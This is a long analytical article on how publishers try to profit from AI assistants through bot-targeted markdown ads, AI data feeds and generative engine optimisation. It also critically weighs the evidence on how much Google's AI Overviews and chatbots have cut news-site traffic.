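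Where the text is stored matters a lot to an advertiser because it affects how long the ad lasts. A copy in an index lasts until the next crawl replaces it, so the ad would drop out soon after the campaign ended. Text absorbed in training could last as long as people use that model, but the ads were only about six weeks old when the interview appeared, which left little time for a company to train a model on them and release it. Time could test whether models absorb the ads in training by putting a harmless, unique detail in one, ending the campaign, and then asking assistants about that detail with web search turned off.

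Goodhart asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to open a Time page, and they repeated information from the ad, according to Digiday's *The case for and against markdown for AI bots*. This shows that an assistant can read the ad when someone sends it to the page. But most people asking about checking accounts won't mention Time, and the test doesn't show whether the ad would affect the answers they get.

### News feeds from Axios

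Axios Direct is a simpler business because customers pay for news and receive it. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Axios planned to launch it in September 2026 and eventually offer three feeds, each for a different kind of customer. The first is for investment companies that will act on what they read. Chief revenue officer Jacquelyn Cameron compared it to a Bloomberg terminal, the financial data service many traders use, without the physical device.

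Customers pay an annual fee based on their size and the value of the assets they manage. Many probably already subscribe to Axios Pro Deals, which covers mergers and investments, and Cameron called the feed "an important upsell for them". This gives Axios a list of likely buyers, but it also means some of the early income will come from existing customers.

VandeHei expects demand to come from companies that are building their own language models and need reliable reporting for them. Unlike an agent ad, the feed can be worth buying even if it doesn't change what ChatGPT tells people. But investors pay for news that others don't have yet. If the same story appears free on Axios's website ten minutes later, the feed's value to them is mostly the ten-minute head start.

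Axios also helps organizations restructure their own content so that language models misrepresent them less often. VandeHei's evidence that it can do this well is unnamed "third-party data" showing that Axios's short, structured articles overperform in AI results. That may owe as much to Axios's reputation, which clients can't copy, as to its format. Axios also has a conflict of interest to manage, since it may have to report on the organizations whose image it is improving.

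### The Daily Mail, Future and USA Today Co.

By October 2026, the Daily Mail had between 12 and 15 GEO tests under way in the United States, Britain and Australia, and it planned an official product for early 2027, according to *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* (Davies, 2026). The team first identifies questions that customers might ask about a product. It then tracks how several AI platforms answer them and which sources the answers cite. It does this over a long period because the same question can produce a different answer a few hours later. The team then publishes branded content and keeps tracking the answers.

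In one early test, an unnamed personal finance brand's visibility rose from about 50% to nearly 75% of the target prompts. Carly Steven, the Mail's director of SEO, said the answers to most of the prompts cited the new content. The citations are more convincing than the rise in visibility, because an assistant can't have cited an article before it existed. The rise could have had other causes, such as a news story about the brand or an update to the assistants. A similar brand that received no articles would have provided a comparison. It would also help to know the results of the other dozen or so tests.

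Steven doesn't think the service suits every brand. A newspaper's branded article has little chance of being cited on subjects where most citations go to government or medical sites. The Mail looks for subjects where assistants already cite publishers often but the client seldom appears.

Future, a British magazine and website publisher, already sells an AI visibility tool called Future Optic as part of its branded content packages. Digiday reports that Future aims to increase a brand's mentions and citations in AI answers, while Time concentrates on what those answers say about the brand. Forbes has also looked at turning what it knows about its own AI visibility into a product for brands.

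USA Today Co. is reformatting its articles mainly to attract licensing deals. Chief executive Mike Reed told investors in August that the company has to "create and format content for humans and for machines", according to Guaglione (2026), in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*. The company is testing several formats, including markdown, and collecting data on which bots visit and what Google's AI Overviews cite. Making articles easier for bots to read may make them more attractive to license, but it also makes them easier to take without paying.

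The Economist, which depends on subscriptions, has been more careful, starting with marketing copy and sales material that were already outside its paywall, according to Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web*. Scott Messer, a publishing consultant, said in the same article that building pages for agents is pure cost if it brings no clicks, ad impressions or payment. Time is trying to earn that payment through ads.

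### Does GEO work?

Researchers have studied GEO since 2023. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the paper that introduced GEO proposed ways to measure a page's visibility in AI answers and found that adding citations, statistics and authoritative references could significantly increase that visibility. Publishers found this encouraging because reporters already include these in their work.

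Most studies since then have used a similar design. Researchers choose a question and a fixed set of web pages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The researchers then rewrite one page, run the question again and compare the answers. Holding the other pages constant isolates the effect of the rewriting. But *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks measure visibility only after someone has selected the candidate pages. On the real web, a search system has to find the page first.

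The chance that an answer cites a page is the chance that the system finds the page multiplied by the chance that it cites a page it has found. Most GEO experiments measure only the second.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) used a system called AgentGEO to rewrite pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited. The researchers put the original and rewritten versions online and told ChatGPT to fetch them while answering 160 test queries. ChatGPT cited 48% of the rewritten pages and 39% of the originals. With so few queries, chance could account for a good part of the nine-point gap.

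The instruction to fetch the pages matters more, because it guaranteed that ChatGPT would find them. Suppose that in ordinary use ChatGPT found the original page 20% of the time. At a citation rate of 39%, 7.8% of all answers would cite the page, and a rate of 48% would raise this to 9.6%. But if the rewriting made the page slightly harder to find, so that ChatGPT found it 16% of the time, the share would be 7.7% and the gain would disappear. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the research, says that optimizing a page for the answer can hurt its chances of retrieval.

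More citations don't necessarily mean more influence either. In the ChatGPT experiment, the rewritten pages scored slightly lower on how much of the answer came from them and clearly lower on position. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore recommends separate measures of how often answers cite a page and how much the page shapes them. It also recommends scoring each type of question separately, since a page that does well on "what is" questions may do badly on comparisons. An advertiser like Ally presumably cares most about comparisons.

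Evidence that the gains last is weaker still. The survey gives a low grade to the claim that honest GEO durably makes pages easier to find across several AI services, because it found only one suggestive study, without random assignment, and a few industry claims. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) warns that signals measured with one model may not carry over to another, and recommends retesting whenever the model or the service around it changes. Because AI companies release new models every few months, a brand might have to keep paying just to maintain its visibility.

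Competition is likely to shrink the benefit as well. *GEO-Flag* (2026) notes that GEO methods work inconsistently across tasks and subjects and may help less as more publishers use them. If ten banks all add statistics and FAQs, an answer that recommends three of them still leaves out the other seven.

The case for markdown is weaker than the case for better content. Promptwatch, which sells GEO software, analyzed more than 1.6 million citations and found that markdown didn't make AI systems more likely to cite a page, Digiday reports. Oasy, a startup that sells ads for bots, placed ads in both markdown and ordinary pages and found no difference in advertisers' results. Both companies had reason to hope for the opposite result. Google says its search engine ignores markdown files. Markdown may still lower AI companies' processing costs, but so far that doesn't appear to have brought publishers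 more citations.

GEO can probably increase citations in some cases, especially when a publisher writes something useful on a subject with few good sources. But vendors have little basis for promising a client a particular gain, or that any gain will last six months.

### What the advertiser is buying

Advertisers on Time's markdown pages get a slot and a count of the bots that fetch the page. Time doesn't guarantee that an AI assistant will keep the text, retrieve it for a relevant question or mention the brand. Oasy gives publishers its software for free and charges advertisers per thousand bot visits. It doesn't guarantee a mention either. In The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), Oasy co-founder Choy Travers compares the problem of proving results to that of a motorway billboard. The Media Copilot runs Oasy's ads on its site.

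The billboard comparison favors agent ads, because a driver who passes a billboard can at least see it. The value of an agent ad depends on Q × (m₁ − m₀), where Q is the number of relevant questions people ask, m₁ is the share of answers that mention the brand while the ad runs, and m₀ is the share that would mention it without the ad. If 100,000 people ask about fee-free banks in a month and the ad raises Ally's share of answers from 50% to 51%, Ally gets 1,000 extra mentions. The formula doesn't include bot visits, because a bot could fetch the ad many times without adding a mention.

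Howard has also cited Ally's finding that customers who arrive from AI services are more likely to sign up than others. They may already be closer to choosing a bank when they ask. The finding makes AI referrals attractive, but it doesn't show that agent ads create more of them.

Some ad buyers seem to understand the uncertainty. According to ContentGrip's *AI markdown ads draw interest, but buyers question the signal*, buyers expect to pay for these ads from their test or display budgets rather than their search budgets. Jeff Eisenfeld of the agency Media by Mother wanted proof that the placements appear in AI answers. ContentGrip's publisher sells content services to brands, so it has an interest in how they spend their money.

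The sponsorship label may reduce the effect. Researchers at Columbia and Yale had AI agents choose products in a simulated shop, and a "sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection by 11% to 21%, according to Findcraft's *AI agents penalise sponsored content*. A product that agents picked 10% of the time would fall to 8% or 9%. A badge marking a product as the shop's overall pick had a much larger effect, raising its chances to between about 20% and 43% depending on the model. The study used older models, and choosing from a shop page is different from summarizing an article, but the results suggest that advertisers would do best if an AI system picked up Time's name but not the label.

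### What the reader sees

Someone who asks an assistant about online banks sees neither the markdown page nor the label at the top of the ad. Retrieval systems often split a page into chunks and pass only the most relevant ones to the model. Ally's label appears only once, at the start of a long block, so Lane expects chunks from the middle to arrive without it. A bank's claim could then reach the model as a statement published by Time.

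The same splitting can separate a claim from its conditions. The ad's answer about ATM fees promises "no hidden fine print", but the disclaimers much farther down limit Ally's refunds of other ATM owners' fees to $10 per statement cycle. If a system retrieved only the answer, the customer wouldn't learn about the limit.

Checking the source might not help. If the assistant cites Time and the reader clicks the link, Time's server detects a human visitor and sends the normal page, an article about something else that contains neither the ad nor its claim. In an ordinary branded article, the reader can see both the claim and the sponsor's name.

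Oasy tries to solve part of the problem by writing each ad as one short chunk with the disclosure inside it, so that a system can't retrieve the message without the label. This is a better design than a single label above a long FAQ. It still can't make the assistant repeat the disclosure, and Travers thinks the AI companies are responsible if they strip it out. It would be simpler for them to leave the ads out of their answers, as Perplexity has already done.

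## How far publishers' search traffic has fallen

Publishers are losing a lot of visits from Google, as all of these plans assume. Published figures for the loss range from 1% to 89%, mainly because they measure different things.

Google search referrals fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat, which records how readers reach its customers' pages. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the figure from Chartbeat's annual playbook for publishers. Similarweb instead estimates traffic to other companies' sites, largely from samples of people's browsing. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), published at Axios, gives Similarweb's estimates for top news sites.

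Digital Content Next, a trade group, reported Google traffic losses among 19 of its members, and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, gave its own figure to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) covers both. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) uses Chartbeat's published data to compare search's share of pageviews by region over time.

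| Origin | Measure | Sample | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | Google search referrals | Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | Down 40% | Abu-Fadel |
| Chartbeat | Search's share of pageviews | North American publishers | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | From 21% to 12% | Rijo |
| Similarweb | US visits from all sources | About 100 top news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | Down 30% | Flynn and Fischer |
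| Digital Content Next | Google traffic | 19 members | May and June 2025 | Down 1% to 25% | Abu-Fadel |
| DMG Media | Click-through rate | Its own sites | 2025 | Down by up to 89% | Abu-Fadel |

### What each figure measures

The 40% fall is the most direct measure of what publishers have lost from Google Search. It was twice as steep as the fall the year before, which implies an earlier drop of about 20%. If both figures cover the same publishers, they received about 80 referrals in July 2025 and 48 in July 2026 for every 100 in July 2024. As a rough check, Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, says its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

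Search's share of pageviews is harder to interpret because a lower share doesn't by itself mean that search sent fewer readers, as Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. If a site gets 21 of its 100 pageviews from search and other sources then send 75 more, search's share falls to 12% even though search pageviews haven't changed. But Chartbeat says total traffic across its network has held steady. If that is also true of North America, search pageviews there fell by about 43%, close to the 40% in the playbook.

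Most of the loss in North America happened within about six months. Search supplied 20% or 21% of pageviews in each of the first three quarters of 2025, then 16% in the fourth quarter, 13% in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and 12% in the third. A comparison of July 2025 with July 2026 includes that whole six-month drop, so next year's annual decline should be much smaller unless there is another drop like it.

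Similarweb's 30% decline covers visits from every source, so it doesn't show how many of the lost visits had come from Google. The chart's description gives 47.6 million as total US traffic to the top news sites, but Business Insider alone had 30.9 million US visits in June 2026, so a hundred leading sites must have had far more than 47.6 million between them in August. The number is probably a monthly average per site or a daily total, and the percentage decline is the same either way.

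The 89% drop DMG Media reported was in click-through rate, and it was the company's worst case. Total search traffic can fall much less if the click-through rate drops only on some searches. In July 2025, researchers estimated that about 20% of Google searches showed an AI summary, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). If a publisher's clicks were spread evenly across all searches, an 89% drop in click-through rate on only that 20% would reduce its search traffic by about 18%.

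The largest loss Digital Content Next reported has also received more attention than the rest of its range. Digiday's headline was *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, but losses among the 19 members ranged from 1% to 25%. The sample is small and covers only two months, and the data predates the steep drop in Chartbeat's quarterly shares.

### The election baseline

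Similarweb's series peaked in November 2024, the month of a US presidential election, and ends in August, when news is often slow. Comparing those two months exaggerates the lasting loss. August 2025 would have been a fairer starting point.

The election affects the search figures much less. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google search referrals to more than 2,500 publisher sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports a 34% fall between December 2024 and December 2025. If searches about the election had greatly inflated the November baseline, the December comparison would have shown a smaller fall.

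Google Discover, a feed of articles Google chooses for phone users, does show that pattern. Its referrals fell 21% from November to November but only 16% from December to December, so the election may have temporarily increased Discover readership.

The decline in search traffic looks smaller over a longer period. In November 2025, search referrals were 21% below their May 2023 level. They had fallen 33% in the final year of that period, so they must have risen about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, a span that included the launch of AI Overviews. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* also describes a chart in which US search traffic rose for several months after the launch.

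Some of the 2025 decline may therefore have been a return to normal after a year of elections. The 40% fall is harder to explain this way, because July 2025 wasn't an election month and July 2026 had the final weeks of the men's soccer World Cup, which should have brought more readers to sports coverage.

### Why Chartbeat's total looks steady

Average weekly pageviews across Chartbeat's network fell about 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Chartbeat considers this normal variation and, in *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated*, calls the overall change a redistribution. That is hard to reconcile with Similarweb's 30% figure, even allowing for the different dates.

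The figures differ partly because Chartbeat's customers are all over the world, while Similarweb's figure covers Americans visiting the biggest news sites. One company also counts visits and the other counts pageviews. Someone who arrives from Google and reads three articles makes one visit and three pageviews, so a site can lose visitors and keep its pageviews up if those who remain read more.

Pageviews that begin outside news sites seem to have fallen somewhat faster than total pageviews. Clicks from one page of a news site to another made up about 38% of pageviews in 2024 and about 41% from November 2025. If a site had 100 pageviews in 2024, about 62 began outside it. If the total then fell to 94 and the internal share rose to 41%, about 55 would begin outside, a loss of roughly a tenth. Chartbeat describes internal traffic as the growth source publishers control most. That is reasonable,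 but the company sells software for keeping readers on a site, and internal clicks still depend on readers arriving from elsewhere.

### Google's case

Google disputes that its AI features have caused large traffic losses across the web. In August 2025, its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote on the company's blog that total organic clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those after which the user doesn't quickly go back to the results. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told the BBC, "From our point of view, the web is thriving."

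Reid's claim about total clicks can be true even if news publishers are losing a lot of traffic. Suppose that 5 of every 100 clicks from Google go to news publishers. If those clicks fell by 40%, publishers would lose 2 of them, and clicks to all other sites would need to rise by only about 2% to keep the total the same. Reid wrote that users were moving toward forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand posts, so some sites were gaining traffic while others lost it. Reddit is probably one of the sites gaining traffic. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search* attributes Reddit's growth partly to its visibility in Google.

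Her post also came out before the worst of the decline. Search still supplied 21% of North American publishers' pageviews that quarter. But other data from that summer contradicts her. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) cited a Similarweb estimate that search traffic worldwide had fallen 15% in a year.

AI Overviews could raise the share of quality clicks without matching readers to sites any better, because they probably replace mostly quick visits. If 60 of 100 clicks were quality clicks and AI answers removed 30 quick visits and 5 long ones, the quality share would rise from 60% to about 85%, but the publisher would lose 35 visits. Reid also makes the stronger claim that the number of quality clicks went up, which would answer this objection, but Google hasn't published the counts.

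Google gives site owners some data in Search Console, including a report on AI features that Ziff Davis drew on when discussing its own decline. Southern notes that the company's comparison used AI impressions. An impression means Google showed something from the site, so a publisher can't work out how many readers it gained from even a large increase in impressions.

Publishers can't tell from their own dashboards whether news sites as a group are losing clicks to forums. Google could show this by releasing total clicks for each type of site, with and without an AI Overview on the page. In July 2025, it wouldn't even say exactly how many searches had AI Overviews, Michigan Public reported. Google has since made changes meant to bring publishers more visits. In June 2026, it told site owners that it had put more links in its AI responses and added website previews, according to Hutchinson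 (2026), in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*.

### Other causes

Nic Newman, who wrote the Reuters Institute report where the 33% figure first appeared, said "it is not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews". Randomized experiments are better suited than traffic counts to measuring the effect of AI Overviews, but the counts help in judging other explanations for the decline.

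One possible explanation for the decline is that people want less news, or at least less of it from publishers' websites. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because direct and branded traffic had been falling for some time. Branded traffic comes from people who search for a publication by name, so an AI summary gives them little reason not to visit it. When fewer people search for a newspaper by name, it gets fewer referrals from Google, even if Google doesn't change its results page.

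Total traffic to the 50 largest US news sites has fallen 37% since July 2024, and organic search traffic has fallen 42%, according to Similarweb data cited in *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If search supplied about 35% of visits at the start, visits from all other sources fell by about 34%. AI Overviews can't directly explain the loss of readers who used to type in a site's address or follow a link on Facebook. They may have gradually reduced those visits, though, because some regular readers first found the site through a search.

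That loss could be even larger than it looks, since the sample is the 50 sites that are largest now and leaves out any that fell from the top 50 because their traffic collapsed. It could also be smaller than it looks, because July 2024 was an extraordinary month for American news, in which a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race.

Publishers had lost much of their traffic from social platforms well before search traffic fell. Search Engine Land reports that Facebook referrals to news sites have halved since 2019 and those from X are down 75%. Direct visits to homepages and landing pages have also fallen, from a pandemic high of 16.3% of traffic to 11.5%. Chartbeat found that direct traffic to its customers, a different group, was stable over the past two years.

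Social video may also be replacing some searches. Someone who has watched a TikTok clip about a court ruling might not look it up. Publishers can't see this in their referral records, which only show visits to their sites. Social video could explain a gradual decline, but it fits less well with the sudden drop at the end of 2025.

Chatbots could replace searches more quickly, and the evidence for this is stronger. UCLA Anderson Review describes research finding that people who took up language models tended to keep using search to find sites they already knew but stopped using it to answer questions. Their total browsing barely changed. The loss of those question searches would cut publishers' Google referrals even without AI Overviews, although readers would still be getting answers from AI instead of articles.

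Google's December 2025 core update, a broad revision of how it ranks pages, took 18 days and made rankings volatile, according to PPC Land's *Media leaders expect 43% more traffic losses as AI reshapes journalism*. An update like this could explain a large loss at one publisher. It is a weaker explanation for losses across hundreds of publishers, because when one site drops in the rankings, another moves up. Publishers as a group lose traffic only if the sites that move up are outside the group, such as Reddit or YouTube. The update also came too late in the fourth quarter to explain all of that quarter's drop.

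My best reading of the timing is that no single launch explains it.

### Google Discover

Some publishers have barely noticed the decline in search traffic because their total Google traffic includes Discover, a feed of articles that Google expects a person to like. The feed appears without a search, and publishers have little idea in advance which articles Google will choose.

Web search fell from 51% to 27% of Google's traffic to news publishers in two years, while Discover's share rose from 37% to 67.5%, according to data from NewzDash, a company that tracks news sites in Google, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025). These shares alone don't show whether the number of search visits fell. Search visits would have fallen by about 71% if Discover visits stayed the same, but would not have fallen at all if Discover visits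 more than tripled. Chartbeat's data suggests that search visits did fall, since it shows traffic from both sources shrinking in 2025, with search shrinking faster.

Chartbeat counts Discover as part of search in its report on 2025. If it does the same in its quarterly figures, the 12% share in North America includes Discover, and ordinary search results supply less than that.

Discover may not remain a reliable source of traffic either. In June, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google appears to have started grouping articles on related stories under a prominent AI summary in the feed. That could reduce visits to publishers in the same way as an AI Overview.

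### Which publishers have lost most

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat found falls of 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, 47% for those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% for larger ones. Chartbeat labels these as year-over-year changes, but VandeHei gives the period as two years. A 60% fall over two years is about 37% a year.

Chartbeat infers that brand recognition and direct relationships protect large publishers. The browsing research is consistent with this. After people started using language models, traffic to the top 500 websites did not decline significantly, while traffic to the roughly 4.5 million sites that share the bottom quarter of web traffic fell 41.8%. Most of those sites aren't news publishers, but a small recipe or product-review site is vulnerable in the same way, because few people look for it by name and it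 depends on people searching for answers that an AI system can now give.

Size offers publishers only limited protection. AOP, a trade body, studied eight leading British publishers and projects that their Google search traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). Forecasts made soon after a steep drop can easily overestimate how far it will continue.

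How much search traffic a publisher loses depends on its subject as well as its size. *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that AI Overviews are affecting lifestyle publishers in particular. Newman wrote that Google had largely exempted hard news from overviews, perhaps because of the risk of errors. This difference is some of the better evidence in the traffic data that AI Overviews are hurting publishers, because a general loss of interest in news should hurt hard news at least as much as lifestyle coverage.

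Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, search's share of pageviews fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks, including from 53% to 33% in Central Asia and from 19% to 13% in Northern Europe. In Africa it rose from 41% to 46%, but that may be more a recovery than growth, since search's share there had been 51% at the start of 2025.

### What AI assistants send back

Chartbeat told Axios that chatbots weren't close to offsetting publishers' losses from search (*Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, 2026). Pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' pageviews.

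ChatGPT supplied 0.02% of traffic across more than 2,500 sites, or one pageview in 5,000, according to Chartbeat data in PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web*. Similarweb's estimate for the top 50 US news sites is higher, at an average of 0.4% of visits, but it covers all generative AI services and bigger sites. For every 100 visits those sites had in July 2024, they have lost 37 and now get about a quarter of one visit from AI.

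AI services may send somewhat more readers than these figures suggest. Visits with no recorded source, which Chartbeat calls dark social, grew from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Chartbeat treats this as a sign that people are sharing articles by email and private message. Some of those visits could also come from AI apps that don't pass on a referrer, though probably too few to change the figures much.

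In February 2025, TollBit found that AI search bots drove 95.7% less click-through traffic than traditional Google searches, CJR reported. With the same amount of use, an AI search service would send 43 clicks for every 1,000 from Google.

AI services send more visits per article to sites on practical subjects than to news sites. In Chartbeat's network, home and garden sites averaged 10.6 pageviews per article from AI services and health sites 8.6, compared with 4.8 for news and media. Chartbeat concludes that people who reach news articles this way get their answer and leave, but pageviews per article measures how many AI referrals the average article attracts, not how long readers stay. News sites publish many articles that are out of date within days, which would lower their average even if every reader from an AI service read to the end.

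## What people click when an AI Overview appears

Researchers need records of individual searches to see what people did on a particular results page, because traffic totals don't show this. The best-known set comes from Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organization, which studied 900 American adults who had let a survey panel track the web pages they visited. Pew published the results in July 2025 in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed in August 2026 with a fuller analysis that added a statistical model. Both use browsing data from March 2025, so the newer paper doesn't describe how people search in 2026.

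The panelists made 91,121 visits to Google results pages that month, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. When an overview appeared, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on about 1%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview. Together, the two kinds of click came to about 9 per 100 visits to pages with an overview, 40% fewer than on pages without one.

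People also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview, on 26% of search pages with one compared with 16% of pages without. Some of them presumably had found their answer. But Pew counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, so others may only have switched to another app.

Pew had a record of the web addresses people visited but not of what appeared on their screens, so in April it reran every search to see which ones produced an overview. Google could have added or removed overviews in the meantime, and any searches misclassified as a result would tend to make the gap between searches with and without an overview look smaller than it was.

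Pew counted a click only if the next page someone visited also appeared in the April results. Someone who searched for a court ruling in March may have clicked a news article that had fallen off the first page by April. Pew would have recorded that person as leaving Google for an unrelated site, so the study is better evidence about searches in general than about news.

### How often news searches get an overview

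A more recent study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), looked at the results pages themselves. The researchers ran 55,393 searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Each day they took popular or rising queries from Google Trends and had a program type them into a fresh browser with no search history, always from the same location in Virginia.

Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the trending queries. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. The sample is unusual because half the queries were about sports and few were phrased as questions. Another audit, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), got overviews for 97% of its English queries. An overall rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which queries the researchers chose.

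Xu and colleagues had no category for news, but others have measured it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) gives figures from NewzDash, a news-tracking company. MediaPost reports rates from the search consultancy Define Media Group, based mainly on Define Media Group's clients. Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* uses a panel of people who agreed to share their searches and AI conversations.

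| Measured by | Searches | Period | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | All Google searches by the panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries about politics | March and April 2026 | 7.5% |
| NewzDash | Breaking news and major headlines | Published March 2026 | 5.4% |
| NewzDash | National news | Published March 2026 | 14.4% |
| Define Media Group | News | Published March 2026 | 15.1% |
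| Scrunch | Current events | February to June 2026 | About 25% |

Google says it holds back overviews on sensitive and rapidly evolving subjects, which fits the low figures for politics and breaking news. Overviews are much more common in other areas that newspapers cover. NewzDash found them on 60.5% of health queries. Sistrix, a search data company, estimated that the health sections of major news brands faced an overview 72% of the time in early 2026, according to Press Gazette.

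The figures from March may already be too low. In Scrunch's panel, the share of news searches with an AI Overview rose from about one in six in February to more than four in ten in June. Scrunch's panelists use AI more than most people, and it counts weather and market prices as news, so the exact share may not apply to a typical newspaper. But the rise is large, and Google rebuilt its search page around AI in May.

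### What the overviews cite

The audit also recorded 61,212 citations, with a median of eight per overview. YouTube and Wikipedia were the most cited sites, followed by Facebook and Instagram. USA Today came fifth, with 2.8% of citations, the most of any news publisher. That ranking is useful to a company reformatting its articles to attract AI licensing deals, but a citation brings very little traffic if people click as rarely as they did in the Pew study.

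Almost 30% of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results. An overview gives these sites a link that most searchers would otherwise not have seen. It may also take visits from other sites that rank near the top but contribute nothing to the summary.

Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews and concluded that publishers lose revenue when an overview replaces the click. That follows for pages that would have received the click, but the audit didn't measure traffic, and many of the cited pages might not have been visited anyway.

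The paper also argues that Google keeps its advertising income, since sponsored results can appear on the same page as an overview. Such results appeared on only 164 of the 7,583 pages with overviews in its sample. Trending queries attract few advertisers, so a sample of shopping searches would be a much better test.

To check accuracy, the researchers split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with each other on 1.4%, and didn't mention the remaining 7%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of the 100 claims they checked.

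The real share of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers' program didn't read social media posts or videos, and if those supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also caused errors because their forecasts had changed by the time the program read them. Political overviews did better than average, with support for 93.7% of claims. Still, a summary can attribute a claim to a newspaper that never published it, and few readers will click through and notice.

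### Ahrefs and the 58% figure

Marketing firms have more click data than academics do, but they also have a commercial interest in the subject. Ahrefs, which sells software that tracks search rankings and shows which keywords have overviews, published the most widely quoted estimate. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) compared 150,000 keywords that had an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational keywords that didn't, using desktop data from Search Console for the page ranked first.

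In December 2023, before overviews launched, both groups had similar click-through rates. Two years later, the rate for keywords without an overview had fallen from 7.6% to 3.9%. For keywords with an overview, it had fallen from 7.3% to 1.6%. Law assumed that without overviews the second group would have declined in the same proportion as the first:

expected rate = 7.3% × (3.9 ÷ 7.6) ≈ 3.7%

The actual rate of 1.6% was about 58% lower than expected. This method is better than comparing the two groups only in 2025 because it accounts for a general decline in clicks. Law suggests that other Google features, such as answer boxes, caused that decline.

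Law's summary is misleading, though. The 58% is a share of the clicks expected in 2025, after the general decline, but he writes that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could "historically earn". If the top page got 100 clicks in 2023 and Google showed it equally often in 2025, it would have received about 51 clicks without overviews and 22 with them. By Law's method, overviews took about 30 of the 78 lost clicks, and the other 48 or so would have been lost anyway.

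Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release issued three months later, went further than the study supports in saying that overviews "now cost websites 58% of their clicks". The study covers only searches that have an overview, so, as with DMG Media's 89%, a site's total loss could be much smaller. The estimated loss was also smaller for lower results, at about 33% for the fifth and 19% for the tenth.

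### Seer's signs of a recovery

*AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive of 5.47 million queries for 53 brands, found that the decline may have stopped. On queries with an overview, the organic click-through rate fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then rose to 2.4% in February 2026.

The rate on other queries also rose, from 3.2% to 3.8%, so part of that recovery had nothing to do with overviews. If the rate on queries with an overview had risen only in the same proportion, it would have reached about 1.6%. The rest of the improvement is specific to queries with an overview, but it covers just two months, and Seer warns against forecasting growth from so little data. The brands include the sportswear maker Salomon and the database company MongoDB, so news publishers may not have seen the same improvement.

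Seer also couldn't track when each query gained its overview. It labeled each query from the most recent results page it had and applied that label to every earlier month, so a query that got its first overview in October 2025 counts as an overview query in January 2025. Some of the decline during 2025 may therefore come from overviews spreading to more queries, rather than from people clicking less on pages that already had one.

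A falling click-through rate doesn't always mean fewer clicks. Between September and October 2025, the rate on informational queries where an overview cited the brand fell from 2.5% to 1.2%, but clicks barely changed, at about 400,000 a month, while impressions more than doubled. Clicks then fell to about 302,000 in November.

The results also depend heavily on which brands and queries are sampled. Seer Interactive had earlier reported a click-through rate of 0.61% for queries with an overview in September 2025. The new edition, which covers more brands and kinds of query, gives a rate of 2.14% for the same month.

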